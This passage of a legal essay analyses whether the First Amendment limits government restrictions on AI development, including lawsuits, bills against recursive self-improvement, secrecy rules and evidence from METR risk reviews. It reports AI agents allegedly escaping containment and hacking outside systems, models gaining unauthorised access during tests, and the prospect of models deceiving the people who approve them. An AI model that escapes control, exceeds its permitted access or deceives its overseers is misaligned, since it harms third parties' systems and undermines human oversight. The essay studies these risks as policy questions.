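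Courts have disagreed about the evidence of motive in Anthropic's case. After the preliminary ruling in March, a federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, quotes the judge calling it "unlawful retaliation".

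On 25 September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that national security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California, so its decision did not reverse the August ruling in Anthropic's favor.

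The explanation based on contract terms would defeat most retaliation claims. A company that refuses to sell on the government's terms is usually making a business decision, even if it also explains the decision in a newspaper. The company cannot win just by pointing to the article if officials object to the refusal itself, but it has a good claim if they would have accepted the same refusal from a company that had not explained it publicly.

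A developer could bring the same kind of claim over an internal model. Suppose an agency approved training runs at several companies but refused approval to one that had campaigned against the agency's budget. That company could sue even if training a model is pure conduct, just as a newspaper could sue if it lost a building permit because of its editorials.

Anthropic might have argued that the export directive was retaliation too. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the directive. These facts suggest retaliation, but the reported weakness in Fable's safeguards gave the government another explanation. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but complied with it.

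### Lawsuits to stop development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked a court in Highlands County to stop the company from developing new models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The order would work much like a permit requirement, except that the third party might not be a government agency. If a judge gave that party power over speech, the order would need clear standards for how the party used it. Florida would answer that the order concerned how OpenAI builds a product.

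The request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Reuters, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that on 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked for something much broader, an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments within OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform,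 and that OpenAI took days to notice.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Violating another law can count as an unlawful practice. The nonprofits say the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. A private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from their other work, a kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023.

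Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The other two are developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A company could do either without releasing a model, so the order could cover work done entirely inside the company.

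None of the defendants had filed a response by 13 November, so no speech defence was on record. If they raise one, they may cite *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the state had used a public nuisance law to close a newspaper that accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. The Supreme Court held that this was a prior restraint and violated the First Amendment, even though the state had classed the newspaper as a nuisance.

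The nonprofits could respond by citing *Arcara*, the bookshop case, which also began with a public nuisance law. The Court noted that closing the building was not a prior restraint, partly because the owners could sell the same books elsewhere. The order in *Arcara* targeted prostitution on the premises, whereas the order in *Near* targeted what the newspaper printed. An order based on agents breaking into computers seems closer to the one in *Arcara*.

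The comparison is imperfect because the bookseller could move, whereas a developer subject to a general freeze could not train its new model anywhere. But the developer's employees could still write what they liked, with the help of existing models. Much would depend on how the judge worded the order. A cap on the size of training runs would mostly restrict conduct, but a ban on all "development" might also stop engineers from explaining an algorithm to a colleague, which would make it partly a prior restraint.

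An injunction can also face a slightly harder test than a statute with the same effect. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), which concerned protests outside a Florida abortion clinic, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral injunction must restrict no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. The Court worried that judges could apply injunctions more selectively than legislatures could apply general laws. If a judge found AI development partly expressive, the nonprofits would have to explain why human approval for training runs, or better containment of agents, would not be enough.

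The companies might also object to having their words used against them. The complaint quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly. It also cites the warning in Anthropic's share offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed courts to use speech as evidence of motive or intent. The nonprofits can therefore use the warnings to show what the companies knew, although executives who expect this may be less candid in future.

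A judge may never need to consider the First Amendment, because courts usually settle questions of state law first. The companies can argue that no California law makes recursive self-improvement unlawful, and that the Legislature chose in SB 53 to require reports on internal use rather than ban it. The nonprofits can reply that requiring companies to report a risk does not give them permission to create it.

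The speech question could still come up early. California lets defendants ask for quick dismissal of claims that arise from speech on public issues, though it exempts many suits brought solely in the public interest. If the companies asked for this and the exemption did not apply, the judge would have to decide whether a claim about training a model arises from speech.

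## Limits on automated AI research and development

Several bills would go beyond requiring reports or approvals and limit automated AI research, in which AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers used to do. A developer could argue that the First Amendment protects scientific research even if nobody publishes the results. Courts have given this argument some support, but they have also let governments forbid experiments, and the argument weakens as people do less of the research. A rule that stopped researchers from sharing their findings with each other would be much harder to defend.

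### How far AI companies have automated research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

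Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Choosing which experiment to run also takes judgement, but the best model tested outperformed human experts who tried the same problems. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The efficiency estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

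Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished company data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Estimates of the rate of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

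In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International later reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

A company that challenged a limit today could still name human researchers whose work the limit would interrupt. That may become harder if companies automate their research. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goal of having "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

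### Bills to slow or stop it

On 7 December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and the companies would have to get monthly safety reports independently verified. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills introduced that day, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

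Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported in September that U.S. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. The agency would also license training, and independent auditors inside each developer would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

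Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a broader bill the same month. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules. It would ban superintelligence permanently, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

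None of these proposals is law, and their effect would depend largely on their definitions. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Kwon and Casper note that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. It is unclear whether a model has improved itself if it writes the training code and an engineer starts the training run. A definition that includes this case could cover most of what the company does, but one that excludes it would be easy to evade.

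A court can strike down a research ban for vague wording even if research is not speech. Illinois once made it a crime to experiment on a fetus unless the experiment was therapeutic. A fertility doctor sued, and in *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990) a federal judge struck down the law, partly because it did not make clear where ordinary treatment ended and experimentation began. The judge relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires criminal laws to give fair warning. An engineer facing prison for letting a model "self-improve" could make a similar argument.

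### Whether the First Amendment protects doing research

Publishing a scientific paper is plainly speech. In *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977), the law professor John Robertson argued that the First Amendment must also protect the research behind it, because a government could otherwise suppress a finding by forbidding the experiment that would reveal it. Robertson accepted that the state may regulate how scientists work, for instance to protect patients in a trial. He was mainly concerned about the state stopping research because of what scientists might learn.

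Two federal appeals courts have made statements that support First Amendment protection for research. In *Dow Chemical v. Allen* (1982), Dow wanted the notes of University of Wisconsin researchers who were using monkeys to study the toxicity of a compound in one of its herbicides. The Seventh Circuit refused to make the researchers hand them over. It said that First Amendment protection extends to a scholar in the laboratory as readily as to a teacher in the classroom, though it had already found other reasons to refuse.

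The Tenth Circuit went further in *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017), holding that collecting environmental data was a protected step in creating speech and comparing it to filming the police. Wyoming had created special penalties for people who crossed private land without permission and then collected such data on neighbouring land. Environmental groups wanted to take photographs, make notes and record water quality.

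These cases do not establish a general right to experiment. Dow sought information about a study and did not try to stop it. The groups in Wyoming were recording existing facts about streams and wildlife, while a training run creates a new model that can act and might, for example, break into someone's computer.

Courts have been less receptive when the experiment itself was the issue. In *Wynn v. Scott* (1978), a federal judge upheld an earlier Illinois restriction on fetal experiments and found that researchers had no fundamental right to perform them. The Supreme Court had expressed a broader doubt in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965). Louis Zemel wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there, but the State Department would not validate his passport for the trip. The Court said that freedom of speech does not include "the unrestrained right to gather information". It noted that keeping people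 out of the White House makes it harder for them to learn how the President runs the country, but that this does not give them a First Amendment right to enter.

Steve Keane made this kind of objection in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research* (2006). He argued that an experiment does not become expression merely because a scientist may later write about it, since people can write about almost any activity. Keane would apply First Amendment protection mainly when the government restricts research in order to suppress ideas.

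Robertson and Keane would probably agree that a state could not ban research into whether its governor's favourite AI company makes biased models, but could require a laboratory to store explosives safely. They would be more likely to disagree about a harder case, in which a limit has a genuine safety purpose but also makes much research impossible. A tight cap on computing power could be such a limit. Robertson's argument gives a judge reason to demand a serious justification for it, while Keane's gives a judge reason to uphold it unless the safety purpose is a pretext.

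AI research makes the distinction between dangerous knowledge and dangerous methods harder to apply. A chemist who makes a nerve agent gains both the poison and the knowledge of how to make it. The state can forbid the synthesis because of the poison, even though the ban also keeps her from learning something. A training run produces both a model and knowledge about training. If a legislature restricts the run because it fears the model will escape its developer's control, it is regulating something the company makes. But if it fears the run will reveal a cheaper training method that rivals could copy, it is trying to stop people from knowing something, and Robertson's argument applies with much more force.

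The developer's commercial purpose may also matter. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though courts may protect it less. It isn't obvious why they would, since an engineer's note about a failed experiment doesn't offer anything for sale. A court could more plausibly distinguish academic from commercial research by relying on academic freedom, which judges have developed mostly for universities.

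### When models choose and run the experiments

An engineer who designs an experiment and asks a model to write the code is in much the same position as Robertson's scientist, who set out to answer a question. The research is still hers, just as it would be if a laboratory assistant prepared the samples.

In the *TasteVal* trials, people chose the problem and a model did the rest. If a company works this way, its researchers can still claim an interest in the answer, but they can no longer say that a rule stops them from investigating in their own way, because they have left the investigation to the model. Their claim is weaker still if the system also chooses the problems, uses the results to train its successor and gives the staff only a monthly summary. They would then resemble Zemel, who wanted information but had no general right to gather it.

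Automation alone should not defeat a free speech claim, however. An automated telescope can photograph millions of objects that no astronomer asked to see. If a state switched it off to hide evidence of an approaching asteroid, the astronomers would have a strong objection even though none of them had chosen where to point the telescope. The state would be deliberately keeping people from learning a fact.

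The researchers' remaining claim therefore depends a good deal on why the state is interfering. They still have an interest in choosing questions, reading results and publishing what they learn. A ban on automated research into AI companies' political influence would threaten all three interests. A rule that made a company wait for an employee's approval would barely affect those interests, and might give the employee a larger part in the research.

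A limit on automated research also leaves people free to run the same experiments themselves. Courts sometimes uphold a restriction on speech partly because the speaker has another way to communicate, and a state could argue that human-led research is such an alternative. The developer would answer that this alternative is unrealistic and could cite Sherburn's finding on cost, since few companies would willingly pay people thirty times as much to run an experiment more slowly.

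That is a good economic objection but a weaker constitutional one. Safety rules often make companies use more expensive methods, and higher research costs alone do not show that the government has silenced anyone. The constitutional objection would be stronger if the limit prevented researchers from studying a subject at all. Some experiments on large models require a lot of computing power, so a low enough cap on all research could have that effect.

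### Secrecy rules and the hydrogen bomb article

A secrecy rule restricts communication directly, so the government cannot defend it as a regulation of experiments alone. The most extreme American example is the Atomic Energy Act. Unless the government has declassified it, the Act keeps secret a broad category of information called Restricted Data, which includes all data about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. People call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as the information exists, before any official classifies it, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a government file.

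The rule can apply to research by private companies. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company had developed. An AI law with the same rule could make a company's discovery secret before any official knew about it.

Only one court has directly addressed whether the First Amendment allows born secrets, according to Mark and Scher. In 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", which Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. Morland and the editors wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

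In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted the government's request to stop publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He feared that the article could help a medium-sized country develop the bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let a reader build one at home. He also feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case, which involved historical documents.

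The ban lasted about six months. Another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, then published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, and no other court has to follow his decision. The born-secret provisions remain in force but have rarely been challenged.

Mark and Scher discuss a law that would let federal agencies classify AI research in a similar way. They conclude that using it to stop publication would be a classic prior restraint, and they doubt that speculative dangers, even existential ones, would meet the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Everyone knew what a bomb could do in the nuclear case, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

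The real incidents since then have been much smaller. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. A court could take these as evidence that models sometimes act outside the limits their developers intended, but that would fall far short of showing that a particular research paper would surely cause irreparable damage to the country.

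Mark and Scher are probably right about a court order against publication, but a classification law could instead punish a researcher after she disclosed a secret. Courts do not usually call such punishment a prior restraint. The law would still restrict speech because of its content and would ordinarily face strict scrutiny, but the government might not have to meet the even harder test from the Pentagon Papers case.

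The government could also use contracts. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about its work, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced the agreement and let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. If an AI company accepted secrecy terms in exchange for access to classified data, its employees would have a much weaker free speech objection than researchers who had made no such promise.

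Companies may welcome some secrecy, since they already keep their best findings from rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, and said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Companies would be much more likely to object if the state stopped their own teams from talking to each other.

Such a rule would also be harder to justify than the order in *Progressive*. The danger there was that a foreign government would get the information from the magazine. A researcher who explains a training method to a colleague has not given it to a foreign government, unless one of them leaks it. If the state is worried about leaks, it could require better security instead of forbidding the conversation.

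### What the government would have to prove

The amount of evidence a court demands could matter as much as the test it names. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. The state relied on studies that linked such games to aggression. The Court applied strict scrutiny and found that the studies showed at most a correlation, but California needed to show a direct causal link. Because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof" was not enough.

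In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the terrorism case, the Court required much less evidence from the government. It accepted the judgement of Congress and the State Department that even training in peaceful methods could help a terrorist group. It reasoned that information about security threats is hard to obtain, so officials must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

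*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that would effectively ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government feared that China could obtain data on about 170 million American users. The Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions, although the company objected that they were speculative.

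The justices also assumed, without deciding, that the law was subject to First Amendment scrutiny. A court reviewing a limit on automated research could likewise assume that the research is protected and find the limit justified, without deciding whether running an experiment is speech. The government would win, but other developers would still not know whether the First Amendment protects their experiments.

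Congress could rely on *Holder* and *TikTok* more easily than a state could, because both cases involved foreign threats, and courts often defer to federal officials on those. California has an emergency services office but no intelligence agency. Still, a state does not always have to produce its own studies. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a city rely on nearby Seattle's experience to justify restricting the location of adult cinemas. California could similarly rely on outside evaluations of AI models, at least if a court applied intermediate scrutiny.

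Those evaluations support different conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of confidence in the company's safeguards.

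The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was also fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR's findings on automated research were similarly mixed. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk low as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's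 early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that they had.

Under *Brown*, a developer could use this record to argue quite effectively that independent reviewers had looked for a serious danger and repeatedly judged the risk low. The government would answer that the reviewers judged it low largely because the models were not yet capable enough to pose much risk, and that the models were improving every few months. This is a good argument for acting early, but it is a prediction, and *Brown* suggests that a court applying strict scrutiny might require more evidence. A court following *Holder* or *TikTok* would be much more likely to accept the prediction.

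The developer's control of the evidence complicates its position. It would be odd for a company to withhold the most informative data from the public and then win because the state had too little. In a lawsuit, the state could ask the judge to order disclosure under seal. The confidential reports that state laws already require might also help, although they contain only summaries.

### Four rules under the three tests

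No court has ruled on any of the rules below, so the results are predictions. They assume that each rule applies to models used only inside a company, that a legislature has passed it for safety reasons, and that it does not favour any political view.

| Rule | Rational-basis review | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Main unsettled question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for automated research | Valid | Probably valid, if it leaves room for other research | Doubtful | Whether doing research is speech and, if so, whether the cap is content-based |
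| Human sign-off before a training run | Valid | Very probably valid | Probably valid, if the approval is a real check | How much evidence of danger a court would require |
| Ban on models training successors | Valid, unless it is too vague | Uncertain | Probably invalid on present evidence | How much a court would defer to predictions about loss of control |
| Ban on sharing certain findings among staff | Unlikely to apply | Probably invalid, except for a narrow ban | Invalid, except perhaps for a few very dangerous details | Whether *Progressive* was right, and how far export cases apply inside a company |

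A cap on computing power is the hardest rule to classify. If running an experiment is conduct, the state needs only a rational reason for the cap. If it is speech, the developer will argue that the cap is content-based because it applies to research on AI but not to research on medicine. The state could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that intermediate scrutiny applied to a rule that treated a billboard differently depending on whether it advertised something on the same site. The rule was not content-based even though an official had to read the billboard to apply it. Checking whether a computer is training a model or searching for new drugs might be similar.

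Exemptions could make the cap harder to defend. A legislature would have good reason to exempt research on making models safer, since slowing that work could increase the danger. But officials would then have to decide which research counts as safety research, and a judge might see this as favouring one subject over another. Without the exemption, the developer could argue that the cap stops research the state should want. Limiting the cap to five companies, as the California bill would, could also lead developers to object that the state has singled out a few of them.

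If strict scrutiny applied, the state would have to explain why it could not use human approval or closer monitoring instead of a cap. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would not have to choose the mildest rule available, as long as its rule did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A cap that still let researchers run a reasonable number of experiments would probably pass that test, but a cap of almost zero would be closer to a ban.

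A human sign-off requirement is much easier to defend because the company can proceed as soon as its own employee agrees. No official decides which research may go ahead, so the safeguards that courts require when the government licenses speech would be largely unnecessary. The requirement might survive even strict scrutiny, since it is hard to think of a less restrictive rule that would keep a person in charge.

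A sign-off requirement might not work. If an engineer has to approve hundreds of runs a day, she may stop reviewing them, and a court applying strict scrutiny could ask what the rule achieves. The state could limit sign-off to runs above a certain size and require the employee to review a short plan first. It should ask her only to record her decision, as in "I approve this run." Making her certify that the run "poses no danger to humanity" would require her to state an opinion, which could raise a separate compelled speech problem.

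A ban on models training their successors would leave companies free to train new models under human direction, which would help the state defend the ban under intermediate scrutiny. A temporary ban would also be easier to justify than a permanent one, especially if it ended once a company had shown that its safeguards worked. But if the ban applied whenever a model had written most of the training code, it might stop nearly all current development. A company could then argue that the state had restricted far more research than was necessary to address the risk of losing control of AI.

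The ban would probably fail strict scrutiny unless the evidence changed. The state would have to explain why human sign-off was not enough, and the reviewers who agreed that July's models posed a low risk would weaken its case. New evidence that models could deceive the people approving their runs would make the ban much easier to defend, because it would show that human sign-off had failed. Khanna's version would also let an agency lift the ban for particular activities. If a court treated research as speech, that power could make the ban a licensing scheme for speech.

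Unlike the other three, the ban on sharing findings would plainly restrict what people say. A state might argue that talk among a company's researchers is commercial speech and so deserves only intermediate scrutiny. That argument would be weak if the researchers were discussing an algorithm and not trying to sell anything. A ban on describing "methods that accelerate AI progress" would cover so much ordinary scientific conversation that it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

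A very narrow ban might survive a free speech challenge. The strongest case would be a ban on sharing specific instructions for a weapon capable of mass killing, if the state could show that letting more employees see them created a serious risk. A ban on sharing a trick that makes training ten per cent cheaper would be hard to defend, even if thousands of such tricks might eventually produce a dangerous model, because the harm would depend on many later decisions that the state could regulate instead.

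Export law provides the government's best precedent for restricting the technical information that businesses share with each other. Edler Industries shared rocket-related manufacturing techniques with a French company after the State Department had refused it a licence. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit rejected the company's First Amendment challenge to the licensing law, but only after reading the law narrowly to cover technical data directly related to military equipment, and it ordered a new trial. The case could help the government keep a company from sending a weapon-related model design abroad. It offers much less support for restricting what two American engineers may say about an algorithm in their own office.

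If a state worried mainly that models would exploit a finding, it could forbid the company to put the finding into a research agent's instructions or training data but leave engineers free to discuss it. That rule would still refer to the content of the finding, and an engineer might object that she could no longer ask the model about it. But she could still read the finding, criticise it and explain it to any colleague.
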